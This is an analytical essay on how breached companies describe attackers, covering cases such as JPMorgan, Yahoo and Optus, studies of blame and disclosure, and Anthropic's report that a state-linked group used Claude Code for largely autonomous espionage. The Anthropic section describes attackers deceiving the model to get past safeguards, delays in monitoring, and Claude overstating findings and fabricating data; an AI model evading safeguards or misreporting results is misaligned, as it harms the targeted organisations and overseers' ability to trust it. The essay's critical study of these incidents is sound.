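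The Moscow Times' *U.S. Investigators Rule Out Russian Cyberattack on Chase Bank* (2014) reported that in October officials from the FBI and the Secret Service ruled out the Russian government and blamed criminals. A year later US prosecutors charged three men with hacking and fraud schemes that targeted 12 companies, including JPMorgan, and made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Fortune (2015). The New York Times had meanwhile reported that the hackers got in through a server where the bank had neglected to set up a second login step. The man who did the hacking, Andrei Tyurin, was Russian, as the early reports had suggested, but they were wrong to blame the Russian government. A US court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2021.

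The JPMorgan case shows that mistaken claims of a state-backed attack do not always come from the victim's public relations. Investigators and outside experts can make the same mistake, especially during a diplomatic crisis, when a hostile government has an obvious motive.

A US indictment later supported Yahoo's claim of a state-backed attacker. In September 2016 the company announced that a "state-sponsored actor" had stolen details of at least 500 million accounts in late 2014. Yahoo had strong reasons to want a formidable culprit, because it had kept quiet about the intrusion for almost two years and was selling its internet business to Verizon, which later cut the price by $350 million. The security firm InfoArmor disputed the claim and attributed the theft to professional criminals. But in March 2017, US prosecutors indicted two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two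 criminal hackers who had allegedly worked for them. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, pleaded guilty. The other three defendants have not stood trial in the United States, so the charges against them remain unproven.

According to the indictment, one of the hackers also searched Yahoo users' emails for gift card numbers for his own gain. InfoArmor was partly right, since criminals took part, but Yahoo was right that a state was behind them. The state's involvement does not settle whether Yahoo could have prevented the theft. An FBI official suggested that the break-in began with a deceptive email to a Yahoo employee, a method that ordinary criminals often use.

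### Why five cases cannot give a rate

The five cases differ in who first described the attacker and in how long the description stood before someone with better evidence addressed it.

| Breach | First description of the attacker | Who gave it | Later account | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Suspected state-backed group | The company | Criminal gang (the company) | 15 days |
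| TalkTalk | Criminals "increasingly sophisticated" | The company | Common, well-understood method (regulator) | About a year |
| Optus | "Sophisticated attack" | The company | "Quite a basic hack" (minister); still in dispute | 3 days |
| JPMorgan | Possibly the Russian government | Press reports and outside experts | Criminals (FBI and Secret Service) | 8 weeks |
| Yahoo | State-sponsored | The company | Russian officers and hired hackers (indictment) | 6 months |

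These cases are famous partly because someone contradicted or confirmed the first account. They show that companies sometimes overstate how capable the attacker was, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require a defined set of breaches, such as all those in a given period after which the company described its attacker, and an independent finding on each. Such findings are scarce, and they are not a fair sample because regulators tend to investigate and fine companies whose security looks poor. A company that had strong defences and met an exceptional attacker would be less likely to face an inquiry that could confirm its account.

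*Data breaches and effective crisis communication* (Kuipers and Schonheit, 2021) summarises a 2018 study by Bentley and colleagues that compared companies' responses to data breaches with their responses to product recalls, employee misconduct and offensive content. After data breaches, companies were less likely to admit responsibility or express empathy, and more likely to tell people what to do next. This fits the theory that companies blame the outside attacker to avoid responsibility, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a breach has an outside attacker and a recall usually does not.

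A breach may have been preventable even if the company is right about who attacked it. After hackers linked to China broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft in 2023, a US government review board accepted that China was involved but found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

### Experiments on claiming to be the victim

Unlike the cases, experiments can show how customers' reactions depend on a company's statement, because researchers vary the statement and keep the breach the same.

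*Shifting the Blame* (Muncaster, 2024) describes five such studies by Paolo Antonetti, a professor at EDHEC Business School in France, and his colleagues. In four of them, participants read about an invented cyberattack and the organisation's response, then rated the organisation. In the fifth, executives considered a possible attack on their own organisation and compared responses directly. In the responses, which differed very little in wording, the organisation either claimed to be a victim as part of an apology, accepted responsibility, or rejected it.

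Claiming victimhood often worked better than accepting responsibility. Antonetti's explanation is that people do not understand why an organisation would accept responsibility for a crime against it unless its own failure is clear. The claim worked only when the organisation gave evidence of harm and people could not see it as partly responsible. It worked better if people thought the organisation virtuous and the criminal very competent. This is the most direct evidence that an attacker's apparent skill helps the company that was attacked. Muncaster gives no sample or effect sizes, however, so this evidence does not show how much a company gains.

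Because of the condition about responsibility, the advice to claim victimhood would not have suited UnitedHealth, TalkTalk or Optus once people knew that a safeguard had failed in their own systems. But participants in an experiment know only what the researchers tell them, and after a real breach the public may know only what the company tells it. The effect of the claim depends on whether the audience knows about the failure, so a company that wants to benefit from it has a reason to keep quiet about its own lapse.

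Some of the security professionals Muncaster interviewed were sceptical. James Scobey, security chief at Keeper Security, argued that no outsider gets in unless a control fails, so the victim always bears some responsibility. He also pointed out that companies must usually report a breach before they know who did it. Adam Marrè of Arctic Wolf thought the public was unfair to victims. He said nobody blames a shop with locks and an alarm when burglars get in, but computer systems have no accepted equivalent.

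### Who gets the blame

The number of people affected seems to influence whether anyone doubts the attacker's skill. According to a University of Lynchburg summary of research by Dr Angelis, a faculty member, people see customers as passive and blame the company when thieves take millions of records. When thieves target a small group, people look for a reason those customers were chosen and often decide that they were careless. They may then conclude that any amateur could have carried out the attack and that the company is incompetent. Angelis thinks this cynicism is harder to repair than anger. The advice is to accept responsibility and pay compensation after a mass breach, and to stress the attacker's skill after a targeted one.

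The summary contains no figures. The advice is sound if the attacker was skilled, but it would appeal equally to a company whose attacker was not. The advice also implies that TalkTalk and Optus, which had mass breaches, stood to gain little from describing the attacks as sophisticated.

People's own security habits also affect whom they blame after a breach. For *Divergences in Blame Attribution after a Security Breach based on Compliance Behavior*, Ul Haque, Khan and colleagues recruited 255 people through Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read a story about Bob, who ignored a message urging him to turn on two-factor authentication for his email. Hackers then broke into the provider's server, stole the login details of several thousand people and locked Bob out of his account. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much Bob should blame himself,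 the provider, the attacker and others.

The researchers compared people who used two-factor authentication on at least one of their own email accounts with people who did not. They also varied whether Bob's account was personal or official and whether he mixed private and work email in it, which made eight groups averaging about 32 people. Users of two-factor authentication were more likely to hold Bob responsible, while non-users were more likely to blame outside parties such as the provider. The researchers call this defensive attribution, meaning that people blame someone less when that person resembles them.

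The experiment did not vary the attacker's skill, so it cannot show how claiming a sophisticated attacker affects blame. It shows that the same account of a breach can lead different readers to blame different parties. A company whose customers are careful about security might be able to deflect blame onto a careless user. Security specialists reading about UnitedHealth's portal would probably judge the company as harshly as the careful participants judged Bob.

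### Admitting fault and disclosing first

Kuipers and Schonheit compared eight companies that had lost data to hackers and looked at how their reputations recovered. Admitting responsibility helped the companies, even though outsiders had carried out the hacks, and denial eventually hurt them. Companies that disclosed the breach themselves influenced media coverage in their favour. Those that relied mainly on one strategy did better than those that mixed inconsistent ones. The public reacted less strongly to the later breaches, a pattern the researchers call breach fatigue.

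In *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kortesuo (2024) reached similar conclusions from a few Finnish cases. The organisations that handled a breach well communicated early, took responsibility, apologised and notified the authorities. Those that handled it badly shifted blame, presented themselves as victims or failed to notify the authorities, to varying degrees. Ruohonen and colleagues accept that a hacked organisation often is a victim. But its customers are victims too, and they may become angrier if the organisation seems to claim that role for itself.

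These results seem to contradict Antonetti's, but the two kinds of research cover different periods. Antonetti's participants judged a statement as soon as they had read it, without later learning of a regulator's findings, such as unpatched software. Kuipers and Schonheit followed real companies through the aftermath, when such findings do come out. A company that claims to be a victim could therefore gain sympathy in the first week but suffer more harm over the first year.

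In the case studies, companies chose how to respond, and a company with a minor lapse can admit it with less risk. Admission may therefore go with a good recovery without causing it, and eight cases are too few to tell. Ruohonen and colleagues also deliberately chose both good and bad examples, and they relied on news coverage and official statements. The experiments are better at showing cause, but the case studies are closer to what companies face.

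### Reasons not to name a state

Some companies overestimate the benefit of blaming a government for a breach. Mike Egan, a lawyer at Cooley, said at a security conference in 2026 that clients sometimes have the "misconception" that doing so shows they could not have stopped the attack (Channel Dive, 2026). Customers who had thought the breach was an ordinary crime start to wonder what a foreign government will do with their data, and the story stays in the news longer. Brett Callow, who advises victims of cyberattacks, added that an accused government could retaliate diplomatically and an accused criminal gang could leak the stolen files.

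When a listed company announces who was behind a breach, it also makes a regulated statement. If the attribution proves wrong, the company may have to correct it publicly, as UnitedHealth did.

A company that blames a state for a breach can put its insurance coverage at risk, because many policies exclude acts of war and an insurer may argue that a state's cyberattack is one. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on the Russian military, caused the drug maker Merck about $1.4 billion in losses. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing a war exclusion. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion's old wording did not cover this kind of attack. Insurers had already begun to rewrite their policies. Since March 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly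 impair a country's ability to function.

The Lloyd's rule would not affect most thefts of customer data, because they do not impair a country's ability to function. It matters for attacks that stop hospitals or payments. A company that blames a state for such an attack gives its insurer an argument for refusing the claim, which makes the statement more credible than one that carries no financial risk. But an insured company that suspects a state also has a reason to write "criminals", so that word deserves as much suspicion as "nation-state" when a large payout depends on it.

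Courts and regulators mostly ask what precautions the company took. Denham said in the TalkTalk case that hacking is wrong but does not excuse companies from their security obligations. The Australian privacy regulator's case against Optus also concerns whether the company took reasonable steps to protect personal information (Pollock, 2025, *OAIC takes Optus to court over 2022 data breach*). In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it cannot escape liability merely because a third party did the damage.

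Showing that the attacker was highly skilled can help a breached company somewhat in court, since the court may find that reasonable precautions would not have stopped an exceptional attack. Attributing the attack to a government helps much less, because state hackers may also use simple methods.

### When the claim pays

A sophistication claim seems to help a company most when the audience does not know of any lapse by the company, believes the attacker was competent and already thinks well of the company. Blaming a state adds risks, especially for a company with a large insurance claim or nervous customers. The studies do not compare the benefit of a sophistication claim with the harm if someone disproves it. If the harm were three times the benefit, the claim would help on average only when the chance of its being disproved was below one in four.

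The chance that a company's claim of a sophisticated attacker will be contradicted depends on who else has evidence. Optus's claim lasted three days because a minister had been briefed and the purported hacker was talking to a journalist. The impression that sophisticated criminals had attacked TalkTalk lasted much longer, but the regulator could examine the company's systems and the police could arrest the culprits. An AI company that reports misuse of its model is less likely to be contradicted, since outsiders seldom have their own records.

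## Claims of a state-backed attacker in reports of AI misuse

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. The US Congress heard testimony about the case within five weeks, but Anthropic's statements are still almost the only public evidence of who was responsible.

### What Anthropic reported

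In its full report, Anthropic wrote that it had detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and a "handful" of the intrusions had succeeded. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude searched networks for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post, it estimated that people made perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

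The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but the full report does not explain how it converted these into percentages. The report calls the figure a share of tactical work, but calls the remaining 10 to 20% a share of "total effort". In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, people did about 3 to 5% of the work by time, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gave for the whole operation.

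Anthropic could also count only the work that passed through Claude. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the software that fed tasks to Claude, and that people had built it. Claude's share of the whole effort was therefore presumably lower than 80 to 90%.

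Anthropic was open about some of the model's failures. It wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", so the operators had to check everything it claimed. In the shorter post, which more people probably read, it mentioned only occasional errors.

The shorter post also misstated the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, had already relied on the wrong figure in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, where he wrote that such a volume would have been expensive and asked how the attackers had paid for it. The mistake made the attackers look better funded than they needed to be, but Anthropic corrected it promptly and in public, so it is poor evidence of an intention to mislead.

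### Attacker, model, detection and safeguards

Anthropic's statements in November 2025 fall into four groups, and each has gaps.

| Subject | What Anthropic stated | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Chinese state-sponsored, well resourced, "professionally coordinated", using mostly open-source tools | The evidence for the attribution, any link to a known group, any indicators of compromise |
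| Model | Did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with errors | How often it was wrong, which tools it ran, how much it added to ordinary automation |
| Detection | Came in mid-September, followed by ten days of closing accounts | When the operation began, which system raised the alarm |
| Safeguards | "Generally effective", though the group deceived the model, and improved since | Which monitoring systems missed the group at first, and whether anyone overlooked an earlier warning |

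Anthropic called the operation "highly sophisticated", yet under the heading "Technical sophistication" it described standard network scanners and password crackers that anyone can download. It explained that the attacker's skill lay in combining them. That is reasonable, since a beginner could not have built the system that Klein described. But Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to mount attacks on this scale, which makes the attacker's skill a weaker excuse.

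A month later, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies dangerous uses of its models, gave some of the missing details about detection. In the transcript of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he says the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", when an automated system prompted a human investigation. Anthropic closed accounts over the next ten days as it found them, so some may have stayed open for more than three weeks after the first confirmed attack.

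Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham replied that Anthropic "ultimately did detect and disrupt the attack", which had been "a highly-resourced, sophisticated effort to get around the safeguards", and described how the group had hidden its traffic and misled the model. Blame avoidance theory predicts that a company will cite an attacker's skill when asked whether an attack was preventable, though the answer may also be correct. Magaziner was not satisfied, and said that a request to look for weaknesses ought to raise a flag at once. Security staff make the same request for honest reasons, so a crude filter would block many of them. To judge whether a better filter was feasible, an outsider would need to know how many of the group's requests the safeguards had stopped and how many they had let through, and Anthropic's report includes neither number.

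In the full report, Anthropic says the group succeeded early on by deceiving the model. It writes little about its own monitoring, except that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then lists fixes, including better automated filters and a prototype early-warning system. A reader can infer that the old filters were inadequate, but Anthropic does not say so.

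Other parts of the report do not fit blame avoidance, because Anthropic presented both the attacker and its own product as formidable. A company trying to escape blame for misuse would be expected to emphasize the attacker's abilities and play down its product's role. Graham told Congress that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. Marketing or lobbying might explain such a claim, but a wish to avoid blame does not.

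### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Security researchers objected first to the missing evidence. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that existing products could already detect the techniques in it. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn complained that little in the report could be verified, according to The Stack. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese state-sponsored campaign. State involvement alone is therefore not a reason to withhold them.

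Others doubted the model's contribution. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group said he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wrote that readers still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most evidence of attackers adopting AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show whether AI caused the trends they describe.

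Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham later said the recipients included other leading AI companies. Bell suggested other innocent reasons for saying little. Victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and government agencies have to coordinate before they accuse another country.

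The replies justify some omissions better than others. Confidentiality is a good reason not to name the victims, but Anthropic could usually publish an internet address the attackers had used without revealing whom they had attacked. Publishing it might warn the group that investigators had found that part of its network, though the group already knew that Anthropic had closed its accounts. Sharing such indicators privately protects the organisations that receive them, but a chemical manufacturer that did not receive them could not search its own logs for the same attacker. Anthropic evidently has no fixed objection to publishing indicators, because it included them in its September 2026 threat report.

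### How investigators attribute an attack

Investigators usually start with the machines, and may find that two attacks came from the same server. They then look for signs of who was using it, and only then ask who gave the orders. The evidence tends to get weaker along the way. Eichensehr (2020) wrote in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* that tracing an attack to its technical source had improved substantially, but attributing it to individuals or to a state remained complicated.

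According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), analysts attribute an attack by combining technical evidence, such as similar malware, reused code and overlapping infrastructure, with leaked documents, traces of language and culture, and the political context. A single well-supported attribution takes weeks. Attackers may plant false clues or borrow another group's tools, so analysts cannot rely on the number of matches alone.

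AI may make this harder. Analysts recognise many hacking groups by their habits, or "tactics, techniques and procedures". *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these habits could become more alike once different groups let AI agents do the work. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient hacking group, often working for a government.) If Claude did most of the hacking for GTG-1002 with common tools, the techniques might reveal more about Claude than about the people directing it. Anthropic would then have had to rely more on the group's network, choice of targets and working hours.

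A statement of confidence is meant to tell readers how good the evidence is. US intelligence agencies use three levels. High confidence generally means that a judgment rests on good information from several sources, moderate confidence that the information is credible but not well enough corroborated, and low confidence that it is fragmentary or doubtful. A high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. In a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

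Anthropic's shorter post attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but does not define the phrase. The full report calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without giving a level of confidence. The post's single confidence level covers two judgments, that the operators were in China and that the Chinese state sponsored them. The evidence for the first could be much stronger than for the second.

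### The evidence for a Chinese state group

Anthropic first explained the attribution in interviews and testimony. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. In December, Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

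The working hours are good evidence of a salaried team but weaker evidence of a country, because Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines share Beijing's time. They reveal little about the sponsor, since employees of a private hacking contractor could keep the same hours. The holiday is more specific evidence, but neither Klein nor Graham named it. By Anthropic's account, the first confirmed attack came around the start of September and investigators had mapped the operation by late September, but China had no public holiday between early June and October 1 that year. Without dates, readers cannot tell whether the accounts were active for months before the first confirmed attack or the operators stopped for a lesser occasion, such as the September 3 commemoration of the end of the Second World War.

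The targets fit Chinese intelligence, but technology companies and chemical manufacturers would also interest other governments and industrial spies. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest evidence, because security firms that track Chinese groups could compare the addresses with their own records, but Anthropic kept that evidence private.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought an American model was an odd choice for Chinese state hackers, who could use a private one that no American company was watching. She suggested that the group wanted attention, perhaps to send Washington a message. Graham thought the group used Claude because American models were the best available and American export controls had limited China's access to advanced chips. The choice would also fit hired hackers who cared more about convenience than secrecy. Yahoo's case showed that a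 state may employ criminals with their own interests, and the term "state-sponsored" covers them as well as intelligence officers.

### Whether anyone has confirmed the claim

China rejected the accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A denial is weak evidence, since a government would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible.

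American politicians accepted the claim quickly, but none appears to have offered independent evidence for it. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) announced that its members had invited Anthropic to testify, it cited the company's own assessment. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked the US National Cyber Director when Anthropic had notified the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether the group had targeted American agencies or contractors.

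Others enlarged the claim as they repeated it. CyberScoop reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. At the December hearing, Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", and the investor Michael Coates, a witness, wrote of targets "across the United States". Anthropic had written of several countries, and Graham's written testimony that day referred to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well have been American, but Anthropic had not described an attack aimed at the United States.

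In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, gave the Senate an example of hackers using AI. She chose a data-extortion operation from August 2025 whose victims included hospitals and religious institutions (Defense One, 2026), not GTG-1002. This was an obvious occasion to confirm Anthropic's attribution, but the omission does not refute it, because officials have many reasons to choose one example over another.

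In a separate case in September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA publicly accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese AI developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP (2026)). No comparable statement about GTG-1002 seems to have appeared, nor has any victim or security firm published evidence for or against the attribution. The agencies may have confirmed it privately, or may have been unable to.

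### Evidence that lets others cross-check

Eichensehr, a law professor then at UCLA, proposed that international law should require a state that publicly blames another for a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. The standard does not list the specific evidence a state must provide. Whether to accuse anyone would remain a political decision.

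The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands had resisted any legal requirement to support accusations with evidence. Governments often fear that publishing evidence will reveal how they obtained it, and a strict rule might lead them to accuse less often. To address part of this problem, Eichensehr proposed keeping many independent sources of attribution, including companies and research groups, instead of giving the job to one international body. If several of them can examine the same evidence, no one has to rely on the accuser's word.

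The proposal would bind states, though Eichensehr hoped that a clear standard would also make companies' attributions more consistent. Anthropic's November report would not have met that standard. The later statements by Klein and Graham let readers judge whether the attribution is plausible, but not check it. The indicators that Anthropic shared privately may have met the standard for the recipients, who could compare them with their own records. A recipient that published its conclusion, even without the indicators, would give the public a second opinion.

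Using many sources of attribution works less well for misuse of AI models because only the provider has the prompts, but it can still work for other evidence. The group attacked about 30 organisations and sent its traffic through its own network, so the victims, their security firms and internet providers may all have records that Anthropic does not control.

### How other companies word their claims

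OpenAI tends to claim less in its attributions. For the Hong Kong consultancy, it gave a likely location but no sponsor. It also rated attackers' skill lower. The Stack noted that in an October 2025 report on hackers with suspected links to China, OpenAI described malware of "low-to-mid maturity". OpenAI matched the hackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, which helps defenders compare cases.

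Google often uses the broad category "government-backed". At the December hearing, Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said that such groups had until recently used AI mainly for "common tasks like troubleshooting, research, and content generation". Hansen said some attackers now used malware that called AI models while running, but described this as "still nascent". Hansen was discussing many groups at once, and so did not say how confident Google was about any one of them.

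Microsoft gives Russian state groups names that end in "Blizzard" and Chinese ones names that end in "Typhoon", and uses "Storm" and a number for groups it has not yet attributed. Such names can make an uncertain attribution look settled, but they also let readers find what others have published about the same group. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 threat report that some activity aligned with Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments have tied to Russian intelligence (Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). GTG-1002 was Anthropic's own new label, and Anthropic did not name the earlier Chinese groups that GTG-1002 resembled.

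The security firm Volexity does not sell AI models, so it has less reason to defend them. In October 2025 it reported with "a high degree of confidence" that a group with suspected links to China was using language models. It said that no single piece of evidence could prove this, and that it based its judgment on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and some "nonsensical decisions". It also published indicators.

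| Company | Claim about who was responsible | Claim about skill | Published means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored, high confidence | "Highly sophisticated" | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Suspected links to China | Low-to-mid maturity malware | Techniques matched to a public catalogue |
| Volexity, October 2025 | Suspected links to China | Some nonsensical decisions | Indicators and techniques |

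The events differ, and the hackers OpenAI described may simply have been less capable than those Anthropic described. A modest description can also protect a company, because readers may conclude that the model did little harm if the attackers were mediocre and used AI only for routine tasks. The choice between "highly sophisticated" and "low-to-mid maturity" therefore does not by itself show which company was trying harder to avoid blame.

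### Bias, or a report nobody can check

Outsiders cannot check the attribution in Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, but the report is weaker evidence that the attribution was biased. The attribution is plausible, and Anthropic gave some reasons for it when asked. The company also chose to disclose that its own product had helped spies, and it described the product's role in terms that invited criticism.

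The best evidence of bias is the uneven detail. Anthropic gave about five pages to the six phases of the attack and three short paragraphs to its response, and it did not identify which of its monitoring systems had missed the group at first. However, a threat report is mainly for defenders, who want to know what attackers do, and a detailed account of the failure could help the next group. It would be more informative to compare this report with Anthropic's reports on ordinary criminals. If those described its own lapses more fully, that would suggest that it used state-backed attackers as an excuse, but if they also left the lapses out, the omission would be a habit unrelated to who the attacker was.

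Magaziner's question about the delay would still need an answer no matter who was behind the campaign. The victims and the companies that received the indicators could test the attribution by publishing what they found. Someone would have to examine Anthropic's logs and filters to find out whether it should have caught the accounts sooner.

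## What goes unreported: withheld cases, delay and legal advice

Anthropic could have closed the GTG-1002 accounts and told nobody. A company that considers only harm to itself will keep an event secret whenever it expects reporting to harm it more than silence would. The expected harm from silence is the chance of being found out multiplied by the harm that being found out would cause.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting an event would cost a company $10 million in lost customers, legal claims and embarrassment. If the company kept quiet and someone else exposed the event, the cost would be $40 million, because the company would also have to explain its silence. When the chance of exposure is 20%, silence costs $8 million on average, so the company says nothing. It reports when the chance is above 25% (10 divided by 40), because silence then costs more than $10 million on average.

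A government that wants more reports can raise the cost of exposure or lower the cost of reporting. If fines for concealment doubled the cost of exposure to $80 million, the break-even point would fall to 12.5%. A safe harbour, which protects a company from some penalties if it reports promptly and candidly, would have the same effect if it halved the cost of reporting to $5 million. Outsiders who keep their own records, as Hugging Face did, raise the chance of exposure.

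The rule predicts that companies will stay silent mainly about events that reflect badly on them, since they lose nothing by reporting events that win them credit. It also does not account for conscience and legal duty, which lead some companies to report even when doing so harms them more than it helps.

### Attacks that companies hid

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks on 156 listed companies in the United States between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before or at the same time as outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases the company had known for at least two days and kept quiet until an outsider discovered the attack. In the other 86, outsiders discovered the attack and the company called it immaterial or ignored the reports.

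When a company disclosed an attack itself, its share price fell by an average of 0.72% over the following month, after allowing for market movements, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The price fell by 3.56% when an outsider exposed a hidden attack.

Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as reacting to the damage. Other measures give weaker evidence that the hidden attacks were worse. On a severity index from 0 to 10, hidden attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. The companies themselves estimated the damage at 1.81% of their market value for hidden attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but there were only 32 such estimates, and the difference could be due to chance.

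Amir and colleagues explained the pattern with a model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, in which investors mark every silent company down by the same small amount. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that a silent company is hiding an attack, and that a hidden attack would lower its share price by 5% on average. They then mark every silent company down by 0.5%. A company therefore does better to disclose an attack that would take 0.3% off its share price, and to keep quiet about one that would take off 4%.

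The researchers used the two price falls to estimate how likely investors must think an attack is, before any announcement, for managers to disclose it. They assumed that the losses companies admit to are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss worth admitting, which makes the largest twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the 3.56% fall for hidden attacks gives about 40%. This probability is different from the chance of exposure in the decision rule. If part of the 3.56% was punishment for concealment, the true figure is higher.

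The companies that hid attacks had an average of about 10 financial analysts following them, compared with 14 for the companies that disclosed. The companies that hid attacks had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Their lower analyst coverage fits the decision rule, since fewer observers should mean a lower chance of exposure.

Companies that stay silent about a cyber-attack usually say it was immaterial. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by researchers of their own study, says the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which almost automatically follow disclosure. Their data do not settle this. Companies in high-tech industries, which the researchers took to face a greater risk of lawsuits, made up 22% of the companies that disclosed attacks and 9% of those that hid them. The researchers suggested that the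 risk of being sued makes concealment more dangerous, but they accepted that technology companies may instead be quicker to find and repair a breach.

In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on undisclosed news of an attack when state law clearly required a report than when the reporting threshold left more to their own judgment. A vague threshold can therefore enrich the managers who decide whether an attack must be reported.

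### Choosing the day

A company that has to disclose a data breach can still choose when to do so. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied American companies' announcements between 2008 and 2018. They used the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy each day was for business news, and concentrated on days that companies could expect to be busy. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022), these were dates when many companies were due to publish quarterly results, and the study covered more than 8,000 leaks.

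Companies announced 4.44% more breaches when predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an ordinary news day and a busy one. The median fall in market value was $347 million for breaches announced on a day of average news pressure and $85 million for those announced when it was one standard deviation higher.

A 4.44% increase is small, and most companies evidently do not time their announcements this way. But the effect was stronger for severe breaches and for those with causes inside the company, as we would expect if companies were trying to avoid blame. Some could have had an innocent reason, such as a habit of releasing all their news at the end of a quarter, but that would probably affect all breaches alike.

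*Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, a 2026 conference paper by Jia, Pan and Shan, analysed 19,255 breaches from 2005 to 2024. Breaches by insiders, such as employees who stole data, became public about 79 days later than others, after allowing for the type of organisation and the state.

The study by Jia and colleagues is poor evidence that companies withhold bad news, because its measure of delay includes time before the organisation knew about the breach. Insider breaches take longer to discover, since an employee with legitimate access sets off fewer alarms than a hacker, so their longer delays may not reflect reluctance to admit an internal failure. The analysis also explains only 1.4% of the variation in delays, and its figures conflict. The average delay is given as about 59 days, but the regression implies an average of 152 days for breaches that did not involve insiders. To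 measure withholding, researchers would need the date on which each company learned of its breach.

### Disclosing less than the company knew

A company may also announce a breach but leave out the most serious details. In October 2024 the SEC charged four technology companies with misleading investors about breaches of their systems. The charges followed an investigation into the effects of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The SEC's announcement, *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, reposted by Dissent (2024), describes what each company knew.

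| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC found it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Intruders had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Intruders had read a "limited number" of emails | They had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Generic warnings about intrusions | An intrusion had taken place | $995,000 |
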